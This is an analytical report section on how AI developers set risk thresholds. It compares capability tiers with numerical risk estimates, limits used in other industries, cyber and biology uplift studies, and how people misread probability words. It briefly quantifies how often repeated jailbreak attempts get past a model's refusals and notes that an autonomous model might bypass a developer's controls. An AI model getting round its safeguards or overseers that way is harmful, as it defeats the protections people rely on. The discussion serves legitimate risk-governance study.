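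A threshold of this kind weakens the argument that capability can be tested before release. No set of tasks directly measures how much faster a whole company is progressing. The company can either compare its pace with earlier years, which works only after months of faster progress, or make a forecast. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has admitted it has not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one in the future. Acting on a forecast is more cautious, but it requires a judgement about the future, much like an estimate of likelihood.

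Google DeepMind and Meta included more about consequences in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind defined its misuse thresholds partly by whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale, a measure that already accounts for likelihood. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes and described scenarios that could lead to them. It would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of these scenarios, and would not release a model that gave significant help towards one. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria.

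On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for developers, saying that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive level of capability, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, to be combined with other tests. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but it indicates harm even less directly than a hacking test does, because a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at any particular kind of attack.

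### The likelihood inside a tier

A capability threshold does not include a probability, but choosing the threshold requires a judgment about likelihood. OpenAI describes the risk from a model with High biological capability as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups using known agents. Inferring that risk from the capability means assuming that some people with basic training want to make such weapons, and that some of them will try and succeed.

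The difference between High and Critical also depends on assumptions about likelihood and severity. A model is rated High if it can help a novice make a known biological or chemical agent, but one that helps an expert is rated Critical only if the threat is new and highly dangerous. This makes sense if novices far outnumber experts and new agents could do far more damage than known ones, so that Critical covers worse harms that fewer people could cause. A risk matrix would rate likelihood and severity separately, whereas a tier combines them in a single label.

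The result for the hospital attack depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose 50 criminal groups a year seriously attempt it with the model's help, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing the $2 billion loss. The chance of at least one success is just under 5% a year, which is a no-go in the example grid. With only five groups it is about 0.5%, and the model passes. With 500 groups it is about 39%. The model's capabilities, and therefore its tier, are the same in all three cases.

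Safeguards raise the same problem. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, as OpenAI says, but at that refusal rate an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. That is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers and limits on access. To decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, the company still has to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they will try, and how many attempts the other layers will stop.

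Tiers therefore also suffer from range compression. The three models below are invented. Each attack costs $2 billion, and none would succeed without the model:

| Model | Cyber tier | Serious attempts a year | Success of each | Expected attacks a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P**, on general release | 2 | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | $100m |
| **Q**, on general release | 2 | 50 | 2% | 1 | $2bn |
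| **R**, for vetted users only | 3 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 | $40m |

P and Q are in the same tier, although Q's expected loss is 20 times P's. R is in a higher tier than Q, but its expected loss is one-fiftieth of Q's because so few people with bad intentions can use it. Even if each attack with R cost $50 billion, its expected loss would be $1 billion, half of Q's. Anyone who read the tiers as a ranking of risk would make the same kind of error as with risks A and B.

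OpenAI's real tiers are wide enough for this to matter. Tier 1 for CBRN includes both a model that is no better than a search engine and one that lowers barriers for experts. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and the High level covered every model from that one to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each of these launches, so it evidently did not think one set of protections was enough for the whole level.

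Range compression does less damage here than in a grid with a fixed score, because OpenAI uses the tier to decide which models need a closer look, not as the final rating. A company that examined P, Q and R individually would consider the number of users and the limits on access. But this moves the hard comparison to the judgement about safeguards, which OpenAI says must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model's safeguards meet that standard.

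### Unexplained limits and the developers' reply

One criticism of the tiers is that developers rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did. OpenAI describes the danger beyond each threshold but doesn't derive the threshold from an acceptable level of harm. It gives no reason for choosing five times the 2024 pace of research instead of two or ten. "Meaningful" help for a novice could be a 10% better chance of making a weapon or a tenfold better one, and a test needs a specific number. OpenAI sets numerical scores for its automated tests but doesn't include them in the published thresholds.

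Safety margins are also thin. The "cannot rule out" rule protects against underestimating a model's present abilities, but not against underestimating the number of attackers or against a safeguard that performs worse after release than in testing. OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate" margins when it accepts residual risk, repeating the European Code's wording without adding a figure. It does begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, which provides some lead time.

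Tiers can't be added up, either. If a model is High for both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI has no rule for calculating the total risk, or for deciding whether two acceptable risks are acceptable together. A model just below High in all three categories might need no special safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, even if its combined risk were larger than that of a model just above High in one. OpenAI does consider some combinations, which helps to identify dangerous interactions but doesn't produce a total to compare with a limit. For example, it notes that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the controls the company relies on to manage every other risk.

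The developers' best reply is that they never meant a threshold to be a complete risk assessment. OpenAI bases its findings on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, because tests may be badly designed and scores can mislead. It then considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains after safeguards. It also argues that past releases are an incomplete guide to new kinds of harm, and that even harms that have never happened may require strong safeguards. On this view, it is better to require safeguards as soon as a model has a dangerous ability than to wait for a reliable estimate of how people will use it.

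This is a good argument for using capability as a trigger. A company can agree on the trigger years ahead and start work on a filter without first settling how many terrorists there are. The argument is weaker as a reason to release a model once the filter is ready, because then the company is claiming that the remaining risk is small. OpenAI seems to accept that such claims need more support. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

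## The case for numerical risk estimates

Supporters of numerical estimates want a developer that calls a model's remaining risk small to state how small it is and how small it must be for release. The developer would estimate the probability of each serious harm and compare it with a risk threshold set in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

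In 2024 they found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies could base these thresholds on model capabilities, risk estimates or other criteria, and most leading developers chose capabilities.

### Direct and indirect use

Most industries that have risk thresholds use them directly. A company estimates the risk, adds safeguards if the estimate is above the threshold, and then estimates the risk again. Crossing a threshold could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of leading to a no-go decision.

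A company can also use a risk threshold indirectly, to set a capability threshold. Suppose 50 criminal groups a year seriously attempt the hospital attack, and the company tolerates a 1% yearly chance of the $2 billion loss. Each attempt may then have at most a 0.02% chance of success. The company asks security experts what capabilities a model would need to give attackers that success rate, and uses the answer as its capability threshold. If safeguards would stop 40 of the 50 groups, the tolerable success rate for the other 10 rises to 0.1%, so the company can set a higher capability threshold for models released with those safeguards.

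For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would also let companies compare risk estimates directly with the risk thresholds, but only as one consideration among several. They would give the estimates more weight if estimation became more reliable.

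The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold can restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately, by capability, may be accepting far more risk in one field than in the other without knowing it. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. A regulator could set such a limit without prescribing particular safeguards, which would leave companies free to find cheaper ones, but the regulator would need a lot of expertise to check their estimates.

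The main argument against numerical risk estimates is that they are extremely hard to make. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well how the models work or why they fail. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on terrorists and criminals. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that somebody has to specify which effects count. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that nobody estimates the total directly. Setting the limit also requires difficult moral judgements, such as how much a life is worth, but Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

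A limit also needs a baseline. Criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI, so the limit should normally apply to the increase over the existing risk. Koessler and colleagues would state this increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It is less clear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, every company could excuse a reckless release by pointing to the others. The time horizon also affects which risks count. A limit for the next 12 months would fit the business cycle, but it would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

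### Limits in other industries

Aviation has one of the strictest limits. Under US guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. The guidance allows higher rates for less serious failures.

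The British nuclear industry has two limits for the risk that a member of the public dies. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this principle vague, but unlike a single go/no-go threshold, it gives operators a reason to keep improving safety once the risk is below the upper limit.

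For accidents that could kill many people, regulators often set the limit as a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, the highest acceptable yearly probability is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit 100 times stricter, which reflects a strong aversion to large accidents.

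Regulators disagree widely about where to set such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain treats a yearly probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter at both points. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators tried to do so by calculating how much benefit aviation provides, measured by company revenue, for each death it risks, and applying that ratio to shipping. The same method would undervalue AI if much of its benefit came from scientific advances that never appear in a developer's revenue.

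An AI company therefore can't look up the right number, but it can learn from how other industries apply their limits. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, so a launch company can no longer pass by treating each danger separately.

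### An exceedance limit for risks A and B

A company could draw a similar line for financial losses. Suppose it tolerates a yearly frequency of $10 million divided by the size of the loss, which is 1% for a loss of $1 billion and 0.1% for a loss of $10 billion. Risks A and B, which the example grid put in the wrong order, compare with the limit as follows:

| | Chance a year | Loss | Tolerated chance | Times over the limit |
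|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk A** | 0.9% | $9bn | 0.11% | 8.1 |
| **Risk B** | 1.1% | $1.1bn | 0.91% | 1.21 |

Both risks exceed the limit, A by much more. Their order matches the order of their expected losses because, under this formula, the last column is the expected loss divided by $10 million.

The company should also compare its combined risk with the limit, using an exceedance curve. If A and B are independent, the chance of losing at least $1 billion in a year is 2.0%, twice the tolerated 1%. Only A contributes to the chance of losing at least $9 billion, which is 8.1 times the limit for losses of that size.

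The curve also solves the problem of dividing one risk into many. The limit on the chance of a $2 billion loss is 0.5%. Each of the ten methods of attacking hospitals has a 0.5% chance of causing such a loss, so each would only just reach the limit if assessed separately. On the curve, their combined chance is 4.9%, nearly ten times the limit.

A company can stay within this limit at every size of loss and still have a large expected loss. The expected loss is the area under the curve. If the curve ran exactly along the limit, losses up to $10 million would contribute $10 million a year, and each factor of ten above that would contribute another $23 million. If the largest possible loss were $100 billion, the total would be about $102 million a year. A company that cares about the total needs a separate limit for it.

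### From a scenario to an estimate

This arithmetic depends on probabilities, and businesses already estimate some of them for ordinary cyberattacks. The FAIR method divides cyber risk into measurable factors and uses simulation to estimate the expected yearly loss in dollars, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has extended this approach to attackers who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of such attacks.

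The team first chose the scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on other governments. The team favoured attacks that were already common and those in which it expected AI to help noticeably, and it measured all harm in dollars.

For each scenario, the team then estimated four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

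As an illustration, if 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as gaining access and stealing passwords. It included a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Experts estimated the chance of completing each step if the previous one succeeded, and the team multiplied these chances.

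Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps shows how much modest help at every step can raise the overall risk. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises every step to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time, about two and a half times as often. A model that made one step certain and didn't help with the others would only double the success rate. A capability test of any single step could easily miss the combined effect of small improvements.

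The team first used past incidents and other records to fill in the four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. To estimate how much a given model would change them, it used two sets of test problems, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Experts read a problem and estimated each factor, assuming attackers had a model that could solve it. Once the experts have made these estimates for problems of increasing difficulty, a developer can test a new model and look up the estimated risk.

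Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 whom the team approached, made estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so there were up to 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated everything again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts and produce estimates for all the scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

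In the last step, the team converted each expert's answers into probability distributions and ran a simulation. The computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the yearly loss. Multiplying the best guesses instead would usually give too low a figure. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million. In the type of distribution that Murray and colleagues use for such quantities, the mean is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. Here that comes to $6.5 million, more than three times the most likely value.

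In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. It rose significantly again for a hypothetical model that could solve every problem in both tests. Models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the hypothetical model may now be closer to reality. In some scenarios, AI mainly made attacks more frequent, and in others it made them more successful or more damaging.

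For the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave figures up to 70% lower for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. If all three were 70% lower, the total risk estimate would be 37 times lower. Murray and colleagues accept that their estimates from simulated experts may be too low throughout, and they don't recommend using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

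A developer deciding whether to release a model would also need information that these risk models leave out. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, so the developer would still have to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk. The researchers also estimate what happens when all the attackers in a scenario use AI, but the developer needs to know how much risk that one release adds. It could add very little if attackers already have a similar model.

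### Probabilistic risk assessment in bands

SaferAI's method requires a lot of work on a few scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader, less detailed method. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor core and how likely each one is. They can combine the known failure rates of a plant's components, but a neural network doesn't divide into such components and may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

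Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors a long list of things to consider, covering a model's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and systems, and the areas of society it could affect. For each item, the assessors ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They then write a scenario as a chain of causes, working forwards from the model or backwards from the harm. For a simple chain, they multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

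The assessors express the result as one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and one of nine likelihood levels, rather than as an exact figure. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. The seven levels in between span eleven factors of ten, so some must be wider than a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands make the task manageable and avoid a false impression of precision. A table then converts each of the 54 combinations into a risk level from 0 to 9.

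The final product is therefore a risk matrix and has the same weaknesses as other risk matrices. The report card shows the highest risk level in each group instead of adding the risks together. If the hospital attack were split into ten versions, each a tenth as likely as the whole, all ten could be rated one band lower, and the report card would not show their combined risk.

The method improves on an ordinary matrix in how assessors reach each rating. They must record the causal chain, the evidence, their assumptions, and how far the result would change if an assumption were wrong, so a reviewer who disagrees with a rating can find the step responsible. Team members estimate separately and then compare their reasons, and the highest estimate that survives the discussion becomes the result. If assessors also kept the probabilities they estimated for each step, a company could plot them on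 an exceedance curve and would need the bands only for a summary. The method has little practical record so far, and its spreadsheet was still in early user testing when the paper appeared. It also sets no limit on the risk level acceptable for release.

### Tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to connect such estimates to decisions. It would sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and set the safeguards for each tier in advance. It would define the tiers by statements of the form "X% chance of Y harm". In the paper's example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% chances of the same harms might both be unacceptable.

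A system's tier could change even if the system did not. If a skilled new criminal group appeared, or someone found a way around a released model's safeguards, the developer would have to re-estimate the risk and might have to add protection. Neither event would change a tier based on capabilities. Caputo and colleagues would also classify systems repeatedly, from before training, when developers can only forecast capabilities, to after release.

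Once a company has a numerical limit, it can estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, then choose any combination that brings the system into an acceptable tier. Caputo and colleagues use the arbitrary example of a measure that makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model and costs $500,000. If each such measure removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a company would need 16 of them, at a cost of $8 million, to bring a 5% yearly chance of attack below 1%. That cost might persuade it to look for a stronger safeguard. A regulator could instead prescribe safeguards for each tier, which may be wiser while nobody can measure their effects well. If attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards, a very capable system might remain in an unacceptable tier whatever the company does.

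The proposal also gives a rule for setting safety margins, which OpenAI's framework and the European Code describe only as "appropriate". The margin should match the possible measurement error and be larger in higher tiers. Better measurement would therefore allow the company a smaller margin, which would give it a reason to invest in measurement.

Caputo and colleagues would use numerical estimates for only some risks. Cybersecurity is the best fit, because there are records of past attacks and AI will probably cause small losses before large ones. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so much that even the severity is hard to estimate, and there may never be a useful way to quantify damage to fundamental rights. They would define tiers for such risks by scenario, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions as lower ones. They would define tiers by capability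 only as a last resort.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and others, also draws on nuclear power and aviation. Murray and colleagues cite it for perhaps the best argument against relying on capability alone: a company that doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient.

### False precision, heavy tails and aversion to catastrophe

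A company can state its risk estimate as a range to avoid the common objection that a figure such as 0.47% a year looks far more exact than the judgements behind it. If an estimate of 0.5% could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true value is between about 0.17% and 1.5%. That is precise enough to show that the risk is below a limit of 5% and above a limit of 0.1%. The uncertainty matters only when the limit falls inside the range, and then the company can apply a margin or look for better evidence. This approach works only if the range is honest and wide enough. Replacing the number with the word "unlikely" wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues add that when a team publishes its numbers, other experts can identify exactly which ones they dispute.

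Heavy-tailed losses are a more serious problem. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, enormous losses account for much of the average. The human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario had this shape, and the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. Suppose eight experts put the expected loss from a model at $5 million a year and a ninth puts it at $500 million. The median is $5 million and the average is $60 million, so under a $10 million limit the model passes on the median and fails on the average. A company has to choose the measure before it sees the estimates, or it will be tempted to pick the one that lets it release the model. Using the median would also mean ignoring the ninth expert's estimate, which is hard to justify when that expert may be the only one who thought of a particular disaster.

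When losses have a heavy tail, the expected loss also depends on the largest loss that analysts consider possible. On the $10 million line above, raising that maximum from $100 billion to $1 trillion adds $23 million a year to the expected loss. If the frequency of losses falls more slowly than their size grows, each further factor of ten adds more than the one before, and the least understood events dominate the expected loss. The chance of losing at least $1 billion is the same whether the worst case is $100 billion or $1 trillion, so a limit on that chance avoids this problem. This is a good reason to use exceedance limits at several sizes of loss instead of relying on expected harm alone.

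Exceedance limits can also reflect an aversion to catastrophe, which a single limit on expected harm cannot. Under the $10 million line, a 50% yearly chance of losing $200 million and a 5% chance of losing $2 billion are both ten times as likely as the limit allows. Suppose the company still tolerates a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss but, like the Dutch nuclear regulator, makes the limit 100 times stricter for every tenfold increase in size. The $200 million loss is then twice as likely as the limit allows, and the $2 billion loss is 20 times as likely. Risk A is 73 times over its limit and risk B is 1.3 times over. The objection therefore applies to a single limit on expected harm and can be met by using a steeper line.

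A steeper line also requires analysts to estimate much smaller probabilities. For a $50 billion loss, the stricter limit is one in 250,000 a year. Aviation engineers can support even smaller estimates with component tests and millions of flight hours, but an AI developer would have to rely mostly on models and expert judgement.

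## Can likelihood be estimated well enough?

An analyst can estimate likelihood badly, or the people making the release decision can misunderstand a good estimate. Both problems matter for risk matrices and numerical estimates, and also for capability tiers when a developer judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

### How people read words and bands

The European Code of Practice allows a developer to describe a probability as "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defined "unlikely" for its 2007 report as a chance below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words as the IPCC defined them.

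They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each read 13 sentences from the report, a few of them altered, and gave the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability term. One of these groups saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower one.

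The table of definitions helped very little. Only 7.5% of the people who had it gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely below 10%, and 52% gave one entirely above 10%. In the two groups without numbers in the sentences, the median best estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Adding the numbers lowered it to 17%, still too high. Across all the terms, adding the numbers reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

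Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", which may have confused people. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Again, laypeople interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

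This kind of misreading could change the decision at a release gate. If an analyst calls a 5% risk "very unlikely" and a manager takes that to mean 33%, the risk moves from L3 to L4 in the example grid. Even a manager who knows that the IPCC defines "unlikely" as a chance below 33% can't use that definition to choose a row, because such a chance could be in any of the four. Many organisations have their own lists of probability words, but *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that these lists vary greatly and that few have been tested.

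Safety specialists also interpret the words differently from the standards. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) surveyed 37 graduate students with work experience in the field, 27 of whom had served on a risk assessment team. Their median rating for "improbable" was 10 on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 100 (certain). The US Department of Defense's appendix uses the word for chances below one in a million. A 100-point scale can't show a chance that small, but respondents who understood the word that way could have chosen 0 or 1.

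In an earlier survey that Jensen and colleagues describe, 84 undergraduates gave "frequent" and "probable" almost the same average rating, 72 and 68. The military grid uses these words for neighbouring rows. Confusing them there doesn't change the risk rating, because the two rows have the same ratings in every column.

Better labels can help people read a grid. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with British adults, using the likelihood bands from the UK National Risk Register. In the first, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of three grids or in a short text, then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which one's likelihood had been reduced the most. People averaged 7.6 with an ordinary grid and 7.2 with the text. Only those who saw a grid whose cells grew larger towards the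 high-risk corner did significantly better than those who saw the text, and they averaged just 7.8.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the axes. Labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which reflect the fivefold steps between bands, raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The Winton Centre reports a score of 11 out of 18 for its redesigned grid, but an ordinary grid with the same labels and key scored 10.9, so the result seems to be due more to the labels than to the shape of the cells.

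The example grid uses the less effective kind of label. If its bands were numbered 1, 10, 100 and so on, people could see how large the steps are. Multiplying the labels would then also be valid, and would rank the cells in the same order as adding the current band numbers. But people still got about four in ten of the comparisons wrong with the better labels, even though they didn't have to estimate any likelihoods themselves.

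### How far raters agree

In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) gave students photographs of three public places with unprotected edges, where a fall could be fatal, and asked them to rate each one on a five-by-five grid. Ratings of the same hazard differed vastly and stayed widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief, and to psychological and social factors that raters seldom acknowledge.

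This is evidence against Talbot's expectation that independent teams will reach similar ratings once the definitions are clear. It isn't conclusive, because the students had learned to use the grid but had no specific training in judging likelihood or severity. Experienced teams might agree more closely, although nobody has the kind of experience with AI-assisted pandemics that everyone has with steep edges.

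### The biology trial

For AI, one uncertain quantity is how much a model helps someone who lacks expertise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

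Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no written procedures and no technical help from staff. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They calculate that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

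Other results suggest that LLMs did help a little. In growing cells, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group completed each of 21 steps. After seeing the main results, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

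Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a $2 billion biological attack rises by the same ratio. The table shows the result for three baselines, each assumed to be known exactly:

| Yearly chance without LLMs | Ratio 0.74 | Ratio 1.42 | Ratio 2.62 | Possible rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2%** | 0.15% | 0.28% | 0.52% | L2 |
| **0.5%** | 0.37% | 0.71% | 1.3% | L2 or L3 |
| **0.9%** | 0.67% | 1.3% | 2.4% | L2 or L3 |

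For a loss of this size, L2 passes the gate and L3 doesn't. The trial is therefore enough to decide the first case but not the other two. The interval spans a factor of 3.5, slightly more than half a band on a logarithmic scale. If baselines are spread evenly on that scale, the interval will cross a boundary between rows about 55% of the time. With bands half as wide, it will always cross one. The interval for the trial's main result spans a factor of 11, so it crosses a boundary even in the example grid.

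The outcome also depends on whether the limit applies to the total risk or only to the increase. With a baseline of 0.5%, the increase is about 0.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.81. If the 1% limit applies only to the increase, as Koessler and colleagues would normally prefer, the model passes at every point in the interval.

Capability tiers face the same uncertainty. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help for people with basic training. If that means doubling the success rate at a typical task, the trial can't rule out that mid-2025 models were above the threshold. If it means tripling the rate, the trial probably can.

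### From a test result to a yearly chance

The trial's 5.2% is the share of volunteers who completed some laboratory work in eight weeks. To convert that into a yearly chance of an attack, an analyst must estimate how many people would try, whether the model's safeguards would stop them, and whether they could do everything the trial left out. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and didn't ask participants to buy materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project of this kind alone.

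Other features of the trial could make the figure too low. Participants could use the models only during their sessions, and a real attacker could continue for much longer than eight weeks. If each eight-week period gave a novice an independent 5.2% chance of success, the chance over a year would be about 29%. The true figure could be higher, because people learn from failure, or lower, because some people will never succeed. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say their results may be unsuitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models.

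Combining the tasks introduces another error. SaferAI's cyber models multiply the chances of success at each step. By that method, an LLM that made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three tasks would make overall success about 2.9 times as likely. But Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together. One possible reason is that the few people who complete all three tasks are unusually capable and would have had a good chance without the LLM. If so, multiplying the ratios would overstate the LLM's effect.

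The following illustration combines the trial's success rate with three invented ranges:

| Factor | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious attempts a year by novices using the model** | 1 to 20 | 20 |
| **Chance of completing the laboratory work in the trial** | 2% to 13% | 6 |
| **Chance of getting past the safeguards and obtaining materials and a laboratory** | 1% to 20% | 20 |
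| **Chance of completing the remaining steps and causing the harm** | 1% to 20% | 20 |

The second row is the 95% confidence interval for 4 successes among 77 people. The yearly chance of an attack is about 0.0002% if every factor is at the bottom of its range and about 10% if every factor is at the top.

The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent and each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the combined width on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. This gives a yearly chance of about 0.045%, with a range from 0.003% to 0.7%, whose ends differ by a factor of about 240.

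A trial large enough to measure the success rate exactly would narrow the range only to a factor of 180. Knowing the number of attempts to within a factor of two would narrow it to a factor of about 106. More testing of the model therefore doesn't help much when most of the uncertainty concerns the people who might misuse it.

### How accurate expert forecasts are

Where there are no measurements, the estimates have to come from experts. Before the biology trial, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast its results in a survey. They expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The first forecast was about five times the actual rate and the second almost twice, and the LLM group actually did slightly worse than the internet group. A fivefold error would change a risk's row in the example grid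 about 70% of the time.

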